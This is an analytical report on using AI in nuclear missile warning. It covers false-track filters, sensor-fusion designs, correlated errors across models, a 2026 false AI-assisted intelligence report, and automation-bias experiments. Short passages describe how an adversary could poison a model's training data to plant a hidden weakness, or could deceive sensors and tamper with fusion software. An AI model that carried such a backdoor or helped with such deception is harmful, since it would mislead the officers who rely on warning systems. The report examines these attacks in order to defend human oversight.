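On Blair's timetable, the warning teams report three minutes after the satellite detects the plume, so even instant analysis would save only three minutes. If a submarine missile were due to land at minute 10, leaders would still benefit greatly, because they would have nine minutes left instead of six. Scharre replied that leaders might not know whether to trust the algorithm, which would add uncertainty when it would do the most harm. Disagreement about the software could easily use up the three minutes saved.

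Scharre's main objection was again the lack of training data from a nuclear war. He warned that a model might perform well in peacetime and win its operators' trust, then fail in a crisis. He contrasted this with self-driving cars, which developers can test on the same roads where the cars will operate. Those cars have still had accidents, and he did not think nuclear command could tolerate accidents while its software improved. Mineiro accepted that training data was limited and had no easy answer.

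Scharre said that machines do well where there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Track filtering meets both conditions in peacetime, since thousands of new tracks arrive every month and analysts can usually find out later whether a missile flew. He called predicting a surprise attack a "terrible application" because there is no data and the right answer depends on context. Sankaran's adviser falls between these two cases because it would have many examples of routine errors to learn from but only a few serious false alarms, most of which had different causes that engineers have since fixed.

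A crisis could still make a track filter less reliable. There might be more aircraft in the air, more explosions on the ground and deliberate interference with the satellites, and a mass launch would produce hundreds of overlapping plumes. Recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East provide some relevant data, because the satellites have observed many real missiles there, but most were shorter-range weapons. Simulations can include a mass launch, but they depend on their designers' assumptions about what it would look like.

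Training data also becomes outdated in peacetime. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. The service is preparing a new generation of warning satellites. Some will fly in much lower orbits, where the same launch will look different, so a model trained on the SBIRS archive will need new examples. New foreign missiles cause a similar problem. Stengel said that engineers would add them to the training scenarios, but they can't add a weapon before they know about it.

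### When the "all clear" is wrong

Software that is good at dismissing alarms could also dismiss a real attack. An enemy who knew how the software worked might try to cause this, for example by launching when the sun was in a position known to produce reflections. Scharre also warned that an adversary could tamper with the training data and leave a hidden weakness to exploit later.

A mistaken "all clear" from software, like an officer's wrong dismissal of a warning, would do the most harm to a country that relies on launching before the warheads land. A country without silo-based missiles would have less to lose from such a mistake and less reason to act quickly on a false alarm. Lin argues more generally that any judgment of AI in nuclear command should take into account the forces it serves.

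The earlier crisis example can illustrate another weakness of an adviser that only ever urges restraint. In that example, a satellite alarm has raised the probability of an attack to 49.7%. Suppose a good adviser finds signs of error in 90% of false alarms but in only 1% of alarms caused by real attacks. If it finds such signs, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.9 = 0.011, and the probability of an attack falls to about 1%.

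A second adviser might urge restraint in 99% of false alarms and 90% of real attacks. When it urges restraint, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.99 = 0.91, so the probability of a real attack falls only to about 47%. Officers would soon rightly learn to ignore this adviser.

When the good adviser finds no signs of error, it strengthens the case for launching, even though it was built to encourage restraint. It finds none in 99% of real attacks but only 10% of false alarms, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.1 = 9.9 and the probability of an attack rises to about 91%. Sankaran does not discuss this, but leaders would probably realize on their own that an attack had become more likely. It would be safer for the tool to present the evidence on both sides and for engineers to measure how often it finds nothing wrong with a false alarm.

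### Flagging an alarm or removing it

Descriptions of the Northrop Grumman software differ on what happens to a track that the model classifies as false. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that operators would never see many of them. But Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system would present a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. Both could be true if the software removed the most obvious false tracks and flagged the rest.

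A flag gives an operator a reason to doubt an alarm but leaves the alarm on the screen, so the operator can still overrule the flag if it is wrong. If the software removed the track instead, the operator would see only the alarms that the software had let through. It would also be harder to establish responsibility for a missed attack. At the CSIS debate, the moderator asked whether officials could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed information and something went wrong. Mineiro answered that they could not.

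The wording of a flag also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects a missile being fuelled. A report of "fueling" describes what the algorithm detected and might lead an analyst to look for more evidence, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong. Similarly, "too slow for a missile" would give an operator more information than "false alarm", and the operator could check it against the track.

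Lin offers six criteria for judging whether a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise is relatively low-risk. The table applies them to a filter that flags tracks, a filter that removes tracks, and a restraint adviser. The ratings are this report's judgement, based on the evidence above, not Lin's.

| Lin's criterion | Filter that flags tracks | Filter that removes tracks | Restraint adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
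| Mistakes have minor consequences | Partly, because the alarm stays visible | No, because it could hide an attack | No |
| Businesses develop something similar | Yes, for industrial sensors | Yes, for industrial sensors | Very little |
| People have time to review the output | A few minutes | None before removal | A few minutes |
| There is a clear right answer to test against | Yes, usually after the event | Yes, if someone keeps the removed tracks | Rarely, because serious alarms are rare |
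| The system works without the AI | Yes | Only if operators can restore the full feed | Yes |
| Something else can limit the harm | The operator and other sensors | Other sensors only | Officers and other sensors |

Lin considers a use more sensible the more of the criteria it meets, but does not combine them into a score because they measure different things. The filter that flags tracks does best by this standard. Removing tracks saves operators more time than flagging them, which matters with 6,500 tracks a month. The Space Force may therefore reasonably want to remove at least the most obvious false ones.

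If it does, someone will have to check the removed tracks for mistakes. Reviewing a random sample would rarely find one, because only five or six real events occur in a typical month and the filter should pass nearly all of them. It would be more effective to check whether the filter had removed any launches known from radar, other satellites or public announcements.

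## The Pentagon's 2026 request for AI that merges sensor data

A false-track filter works on one sensor's data, so officers can still compare its result with what the other sensors detected. Software that merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees them could prevent that comparison. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, was inviting companies to propose software that merges data on space and missile threats.

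### What DIU wants

DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* describes the problem as scattered information. Existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that are close together, follow new threats and keep descriptions of foreign weapons up to date. DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports. It hopes the software will find hidden patterns and predict threats "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

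The software must show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and ideally within two. It would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but must cope with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. It must output a confidence score, transparent reasoning and provenance (a record of the source and processing step that produced each part of an assessment).

The results would go to a display for operators and directly to automated command-and-control systems. DIU wants alerts that could support an analyst who has to act on them, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process.

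Companies had until 24 September to respond. The solicitation covers space and missile threats and does not say that the software will be used for nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) discusses the software as a tool for missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use a small stock of expensive interceptors. The speed requirement makes sense for that job because a few seconds can determine whether an interceptor reaches its target, and firing one at a decoy wastes money without starting a war.

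Those seconds would matter much less in nuclear warning. Marsh estimates that radars detect a missile three to seven minutes after the satellite report. Software that responds within two seconds of the satellite data would still wait minutes for the radar data, and until then its score would depend on one kind of sensor. Hays warns that using automation to speed up the process could bypass the sensors meant to corroborate the first report.

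### The link to nuclear modernisation

The project still matters for nuclear warning because the two missions share equipment. According to Hays, upgrades to the American early-warning radars also connected them to missile defence. He says the Pentagon's effort to link sensors and weapons across the armed services focuses on conventional operations, but its tools for detecting threats and sharing information could also serve nuclear forces. Participants at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) worried that AI models could spread into nuclear systems in this way without having been designed for that purpose.

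DIU's project is separate from FORGE, the new ground system for the missile-warning satellites. Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award* announced a contract for another part of FORGE. One of FORGE's aims is better data fusion, so its engineers will have to make some of the same choices as DIU's contractors.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States already uses "classic AI", meaning software with hand-written rules, to merge data from several command centres for tactical early warning. Engineers can read those rules to work out what the software will do when two sources conflict, but they have to test a model that has learned from examples, because it has no such rules to read.

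Like Wolfsthal, the workshop's participants knew of no agreed American guidance on using AI in NC3. They also knew of no metrics for judging proposals. The Federation of American Scientists recommends first checking whether simpler technology or a change of doctrine could achieve the same result with less risk. In January 2026, Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

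Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and give leaders time to consult more people. But he says fusion software must preserve "corroborated indications from independent sensors" while it separates real launches from decoys, natural phenomena and cyberattacks. DIU asks for provenance, which could help, but its list does not require the software to show what each sensor's data would indicate on its own.

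Hays also sorts uses of AI in NC3 by risk. He rates flagging anomalies and monitoring equipment as low risk, and ranking information for command centres as medium risk because it changes what leaders see. He rates automated threat assessment by opaque models as high risk because it could reduce the time people have to decide. A single product like the one DIU describes could do all three, so approving it for the low-risk uses would not show that it was safe for the others.

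### Early and late fusion

Whether officers can compare readings from different sensors depends largely on when the software merges them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early, mid-level and late fusion.

In early fusion, the software first matches the infrared and radar measurements by time and position. It then combines them into one set of numbers, which a single model classifies. The model might report a missile with 97% confidence. The software never produces an answer from the radar alone, so a person cannot ask to see one.

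In late fusion, separate software analyses each sensor's data. The satellite software might report a missile with high confidence, while the radar software might report that the area is in view but empty. A rule or another model then combines these results. If the display also shows the separate results, an officer can see that they conflict before reading the combined score.

Mid-level fusion falls between the two. Separate software picks out features from each stream, such as the brightness of a plume or the speed of a radar track, and one model classifies all the features together.

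| Method | What the software merges | What an officer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw or lightly processed measurements | Nothing, unless the original feeds stay on the display |
| Mid-level fusion | Features from each sensor | Individual features, if the software shows them |
| Late fusion, verdicts shown | Each sensor's conclusion | The satellite's verdict against the radar's |
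| Late fusion, only the total shown | Each sensor's conclusion | Nothing, although the software holds the verdicts |

Merging sensor data early can make detection more sensitive, which matters if the weapon is hard to detect. For example, a radar return might be too faint for the radar software to report but appear exactly where the satellite detected a plume. Late fusion could lose the return because the radar software discards it before the streams are combined. An early-fusion model could use both signals and detect the missile.

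A system labeled "late fusion" may not produce separate verdicts either. One system that Zhou and colleagues class as late fusion processes camera and radar data separately, but joins their features near the end without producing a verdict from each. A buyer who wants officers to compare the sensors would have to ask explicitly for separate verdicts.

### Models that come to rely on one input

A merged model may receive radar data and still make little use of them. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposed that a model trained on several inputs tends to rely on whichever it can learn from fastest. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, so if the satellite data already give the right answer in most of the examples, the model has few errors left from which to learn to use the radar. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025), a survey, describes the same pattern in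 models that combine sound and video, where the better-performing input comes to dominate the output.

Adding inputs can raise a model's accuracy while making it rely less on an existing input. *Merit* (2026) describes a model that decodes a listener's attention from brain recordings. When its developers added data on behaviour, accuracy rose from 69% to 82%, but the part of the accuracy that depended on the brain recordings fell from 40 percentage points to 22. A perfect model would also rely less on one input if another supplied the same information, so the drop isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, developers cannot tell from a rise in overall accuracy whether each sensor still serves as a check.

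The most direct test covers cases where the inputs disagree. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, studied models that are given the words, voice and face from a video clip and judge whether the speaker feels positive or negative. In sarcastic clips, for example, the words suggest one answer while the voice and face suggest the other.

When the words, voice and face all agreed, the researchers' main merged model was right in 90–98% of cases, depending on the collection of clips. When the words were misleading and the voice or face pointed to the right answer, it was right in 17–59%. After the researchers removed the words, the same model got 63–87% of those conflicting cases right. It could use the voice and face, but it gave them too little weight when words were present.

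This gap is large partly because the researchers counted a case as a conflict only if the words were wrong and another input was right, so a model that relied on words was bound to do badly. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, but increasing one from 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters did not solve the problem. Three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, lost 46 to 53 percentage points of accuracy on misleading clips when the researchers added a transcript to the silent video.

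This weakness could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose the sensors agree in 99% of the test cases. A model that gets 95% of those right but only 40% of the cases where they conflict would score above 94% overall. For missile warning, a buyer would need a separate test of only conflicting cases, including many in which the satellite is wrong.

The available data could make the problem worse. American satellites observe launches around the world, and many of those missiles never come within range of an American early-warning radar. The archive would therefore often pair a real launch with an empty radar record, and a model trained on it could learn that an empty record is only weak evidence against a launch. That is true of a short-range missile fired on the other side of the world, but badly wrong for a missile that should already be in the radar's view. The training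 data would have to record when each radar could have detected the missile.

Engineers should measure this coverage instead of assuming it. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two detectors on the same road scenes, one using only a camera and the other using only lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The number of objects that the camera found and lidar missed was highest at 10 to 30 metres, which contradicts a common belief that lidar is always better at close range.

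### An example in which the radar detects nothing

The illustrative sensors from earlier show how much this could matter. After a satellite alarm in a quiet period, the odds of an attack are about 1 in 1,000. Several minutes later, the missile should be in view of a working radar, but the radar detects nothing. By Bayes' rule, the radar result lowers the odds about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100,000. A merged model that does not use that result would leave the odds at 1 in 1,000.

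A model might also use the radar but give it too little weight. The table includes a model that uses the square root of the correct likelihood ratio, so evidence that should change the odds a hundredfold changes them only tenfold. The table also includes the earlier crisis, in which the odds of an attack start at one to a thousand. All the figures assume that the two sensors' errors are independent.

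| Situation after a satellite alarm | Probability of attack, radar weighed correctly | Radar given too little weight | Radar ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, radar detects nothing | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Crisis, radar detects nothing | 1% | 9% | 49.7% |
| Quiet period, radar detects a missile | 49.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Crisis, radar detects a missile | 99.9% | 97% | 49.7% |

In a quiet period, a model that ignores an empty radar overstates the odds of attack a hundredfold, but leaders would probably dismiss the score with or without the error. In a crisis, the same mistake makes a probable false alarm look like an even chance of nuclear attack. If the radar does detect a missile, a model that ignores the detection will underestimate the danger.

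Even if a model weighs everything correctly, a single probability doesn't tell officers what to look for. In the crisis, a satellite alarm and an empty radar give a 1% probability of attack. In the earlier example of a quiet period in which the radar repeats a tenth of the satellite's false alarms, an alarm from both sensors also gives about 1%. In the first case, officers should look for a fault or a reflection affecting the satellite. In the second, they should look for something that could mislead both sensors, or for a real missile that is not part of an attack.

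### Ways to keep the disagreement visible

Late fusion can also lose the disagreement when it combines the verdicts. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses Dempster's rule, in which each source assigns shares of belief to the possible answers and may leave some unassigned.

Suppose the satellite software assigns 90% to an attack and leaves 10% uncommitted. The radar software assigns 80% to no attack and leaves 20% uncommitted. Multiplying the shares gives four combinations:

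- The satellite supports an attack and the radar is uncommitted: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.
- The satellite is uncommitted and the radar supports no attack: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.
- Both are uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.
- The satellite supports an attack and the radar supports no attack: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

Dempster's rule discards the 72% because the two conclusions cannot both be true. It then scales the remaining 28% up to 100%, which gives 64% for an attack, 29% for no attack and 7% uncommitted. That looks like a moderately confident warning, although most of the original belief was in conflict.

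The simplest remedy is to report the conflict too. The emotion-recognition system can do this because it uses the original verdicts to calculate a separate measure of disagreement. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which deals with AI systems that draw on several documents, offers another remedy, a rule that can add the conflicting share to the uncommitted share. In the missile example, the output would be 18% for an attack, 8% for no attack and 74% unresolved. An officer would see at once that the evidence did not support a firm conclusion either way.

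A model that merges data earlier doesn't produce separate verdicts, but engineers can approximate them by running it again with some inputs removed. Wang and colleagues did this and measured how well disagreement between the model's answers identified the true conflicts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.92. When they looked for signs of conflict in the model's internal state, the score was only 0.53 to 0.60 on three of the four collections.

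This method also gives false signals of conflict. On one collection, the video-only and text-only answers disagreed in 73% of the cases where the inputs conflicted and in 27% of the cases where the inputs agreed. With so many false signals, missile warning officers would soon learn to ignore them. Better single-sensor models would reduce the number of false signals, so developers would need to train and test the model on each sensor alone as well as on the merged data.

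The confidence score that DIU wants would not do this job by itself. *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) found that the confidence of a model that merges inputs could rise after researchers removed one. Losing evidence should normally lower a model's confidence, or at least not raise it. If removing the radar data raises the model's confidence, the officer needs to know whether the radar contradicted the satellite or the score is unreliable.

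Provenance could help more, depending on what it records. A list of sources might include a radar that detected nothing, one that was switched off and one whose data the model did not use, without distinguishing between them. A useful record would show whether each sensor detected a missile, whether it was working, whether it should have been able to detect the missile, and how the score would change without its data. This would fit in a few lines on a screen. DIU's requirement is broad enough to include all of this, but a company could also meet it with a bare list of sources.

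The direct feed to automated systems needs the same details. An operator who sees two conflicting verdicts can telephone a radar site, but a computer cannot detect the conflict if it receives only a score. If the feed also included the verdicts, engineers could program the receiving system to stop and alert a person whenever the verdicts conflicted.

### Would a second AI model help?

A government might try to replace the lost comparison by asking another company's model to assess the same data. Agreement between the two models would be strong evidence if they made mistakes independently, but measurements of language models suggest that their mistakes are far from independent.

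Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A buyer who chose the two best models available might therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

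Later studies have found the same thing in other tasks:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors had no linear relationship, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, the correlation was about 0.91 when the same model answered twice and 0.59 between different models.
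- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independent errors would predict. Mixing different models removed only part of the problem.

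Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI in software development, cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models produced less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that the most varied groups of models gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other groups of similar ability, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

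Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In one test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the false agreement rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, the false agreement rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

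The earlier model accepts one in ten of the satellite's false alarms and every real launch. If a second model does equally well on the same satellite data, and the correlation between their errors is 0.26, the formula shows that both would accept 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 0.09 = 3.3% of the false alarms, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The table gives the probability of an attack in a quiet period if everything listed reports an attack.

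| Evidence of an attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| Satellite and one model | 1% |
| Satellite and two models, error correlation 0.36 | 2.3% |
| Satellite and two models, error correlation 0.26 | 2.9% |
| Satellite and two models, independent errors | 9% |
| Satellite, one model and an independent radar | 91% |

The second model, like a radar that shares some of the satellite's errors, is better at exposing a mistake than at confirming an alarm. It would reject about two-thirds of the false alarms the first model accepted. A government could reasonably use a second model to raise doubts, as long as officers did not treat its agreement as confirmation.

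These correlations come from language models that were mostly answering questions, and nobody appears to have published similar measurements for missile-warning software. Errors in that software could be less correlated because it would do a narrower job, or more correlated because two American companies would probably have to train their models on the same government archive of launches.

A better way to use two models would be to give one only satellite data and the other only radar data. Their errors should then overlap less, because a reflection that misleads one would not appear in the other's data. But they could still share errors if their training labels came from a common source. For example, if analysts had labelled old radar tracks from satellite reports, the radar model could learn some of the satellites' mistakes. Testing both models on the same false alarms would show how often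 they shared errors.

### Deliberate deception

So far, the errors have been accidental, but an adversary might also try to mislead a sensor to cause a false alarm or hide a real attack. Hays warns that AI would give adversaries more to attack, including the data used to train a model.

When sensors produce separate verdicts, deceiving one creates a disagreement that officers can investigate, but deceiving one may be enough to mislead a merged model that relies mostly on that sensor. Zhou and colleagues tested five systems that combine cameras and radar for self-driving cars, degrading one sensor's data at a time. Moderate changes to the camera images severely reduced performance, even though the radar data were intact. Changes to the radar data had smaller effects, which the researchers attribute partly to how heavily the systems depended on the camera.

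*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) found that robots can perform worse when they merge data from a faulty sensor and a sound one than when they use the sound one alone. Leading systems lost 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard measure of how well they recognised their surroundings. A design that estimated each sensor's reliability and gave less weight to doubtful data lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for a strong competing design. A missile-warning model could use the same approach, but an adversary might then try to make a sound sensor look unreliable.

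If a rule always required the sensors to agree, an adversary could block a true warning by disabling one of them. Officers would therefore need a separate procedure for warnings that arrive while one sensor is not working.

Comparing sensors also has limits. Zhou and colleagues did not test attacks on both sensors at once, which could leave no disagreement to notice. They also did not test attacks on the fusion software. An adversary who altered that software could make the merged display false even while the satellite and radar worked correctly, and officers could discover this only if they still had the original feeds.

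## The 2026 false ship report and experiments on trusting machine advice

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report, which an analyst had produced using an AI chatbot, was false. It was not a missile warning, but the chatbot had merged different kinds of source into one conclusion, and people began to act on it before anyone checked it.

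Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four anonymous people familiar with the incident, and the other press accounts repeat what those four said.

### From a cargo list to a boarding party

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

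Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials stopped the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence and discovered the chatbot's mistake. The Jerusalem Post, however, credits a Special Operations Command analyst with the discovery. It also says this analyst had used the chatbot, so the newspaper may have confused the person who made the error with the people who found it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

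In the opinion of one source who spoke to CNN, the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but nobody can know how China would have responded. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

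### What the Cold War checks would have caught

Under dual phenomenology, satellites and radars must each detect a missile before NORAD's commander reports high confidence. The chatbot also used two kinds of source, but they may not both have pointed to nuclear components. For example, the manifest might have listed an ambiguous piece of machinery, and an intercepted message might have mentioned the ship for an unrelated reason. Someone who read only the finished report could easily have mistaken one guess for a finding that two sources supported.

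The ship report was formatted like any other intelligence report, which, according to CNN, apparently gave the flawed analysis more authority. An officer who received the chatbot's raw answer would at least have known where it came from. In June 1980, by contrast, the strange numbers on SAC's display gave officers a reason for doubt.

People found the error by checking the original material, as they did in 1979 and 1980, but this time they found it late. In November 1979 officers noticed the contradiction within about a minute because the sensor data was already in front of them. In 2026 someone had to go back to the intelligence behind the report, and by then aircraft had taken off. Officials can usually postpone boarding a ship for a few hours without losing much. They would have only minutes to respond to a missile warning, so they couldn't use original data that takes an hour to find.

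There was also no firm rule requiring anyone to look sooner, like the one SAC followed after the June 1980 alarms. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

Keeping information in separate systems can also be dangerous. In late February 2026, an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note had gone unseen and that the military's systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Software that showed the note to the people choosing targets might have saved those children. The ship report was dangerous because the merged product hid how weak its evidence was, and a product that displayed contrary evidence could have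 reduced the danger.

### How often people accept wrong advice

People misidentified cargoes long before chatbots existed. One incident can't show how often people would catch an AI's mistakes, but experiments can give a rough idea. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they randomly varied whether the advice was correct. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

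They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Some of these changes were improvements, so the figure measures how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. Reliance on the AI was highest among people with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI, who changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a little familiarity with AI can make people more dependent on it. That is a concern for the Pentagon, whose January 2026 strategy aims to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel.

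For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Civilians | West Point cadets |
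|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice in which the person switched to the wrong answer (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |
| Agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, minus those who disagreed | +26.6 points | −6.9 points |

The figures for wrong advice understate how persuasive it was, because they include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and there was no correct answer to overturn. If first answers were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice overturned roughly 35% of the civilians' correct answers and 11% of the cadets'.

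The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the civilians responded almost the same way to both. The researchers think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, and the cadets were already better at identifying aircraft.

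The cadets' responses did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to accept advice. If so, replacing the software with a confident human analyst would not remove the problem.

### Too little trust

People can also reject correct advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that this happened about 45% of the time in both groups, and conclude that people discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

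Their numbers don't support that conclusion. The 45% appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those rounds had correct advice. If so, people kept their first answer in about nine out of ten rounds when the AI was right. Many of them must have kept it because it already matched the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate people's distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers.

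The earlier experiment is better evidence that advice can help. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Those with the most background had apparently learned when to accept a correction.

Trusting a machine too little can be disastrous. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. A rule that officers must always distrust the software would have helped in 1983, when Petrov correctly overrode a false warning, but at best it would have made no difference in 1988.

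### Trained crews in the field

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews operating the American Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friend from foe. The crews also defaulted to the automated settings as established practice.

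These were trained people using real weapons, so the cadets' results don't prove that training solves the problem. Army investigators found a culture of unquestioning trust, so training may even have contributed to the accidents. Kahn and colleagues note that standard instructions that call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants can also lead to serious errors, even when no individual is biased. In June 1980, the officers deferred to a faulty display partly because they were following checklists.

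The Patriot accidents don't give an error rate, because calculating one would require knowing how often crews correctly rejected a wrong classification. Investigators rarely examine such rejections because they cause no accident.

A more recent accident shows that the response can be slow even after someone notices a mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 after what TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* calls a "cascading series of problems". According to the Navy investigation described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a military lawyer with the carrier strike group saw friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order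 to cease fire for almost five minutes.

On Blair's timetable for a submarine attack, six minutes would remain after the first warning report. Five minutes of hesitation would leave one minute, even if someone had already recognised that the alarm was false.

### How far the experiments apply to warning crews

Neither experiment tested people who assess missile warnings. The table lists the main differences and how each might change the chance of accepting a false alarm.

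| Aircraft experiments | Missile-warning centre | Likely effect on accepting a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was wrong about half the time | A good AI would rarely be wrong about a serious alarm | More likely |
| A picture of the aircraft let people check the advice | Software may have merged the sensor data | More likely if the original data is hidden |
| People had seconds to identify each aircraft | Crews have a few minutes | Less likely if they use the time to check |
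| People worked alone | Crews confer | Less likely if they see different data |
| Friendly and enemy aircraft both seemed plausible | No nuclear missile attack has ever occurred | Less likely in peacetime, but more likely in a crisis |
| Mistakes had no real consequences | A mistake could contribute to nuclear war | Unclear |

In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This is some evidence for the first row and for Podvig's suspicion that Oko's unreliability kept its operators alert.

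Fear of the consequences might lead some officers to check a warning more carefully, and others to report a doubtful one because they did not want to be the person who dismissed a real attack.

Given these differences, the experiments are more useful for identifying what changes the error rate than for estimating it. Still, a calculation shows why one officer should not be the only check. If an AI produced one convincing false alarm a year and the officer on duty accepted 8.3% of them, as the cadets did, the officer would confirm a false attack about once every 12 years. At the civilians' rate, it would happen about once every five and a half years.

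The experiments also tested only one kind of automation bias, following a wrong recommendation. They did not test whether participants would miss something because the software failed to flag it. That second error matters most for a filter that removes tracks from the screen, since operators might take an empty display as proof that nothing is happening.

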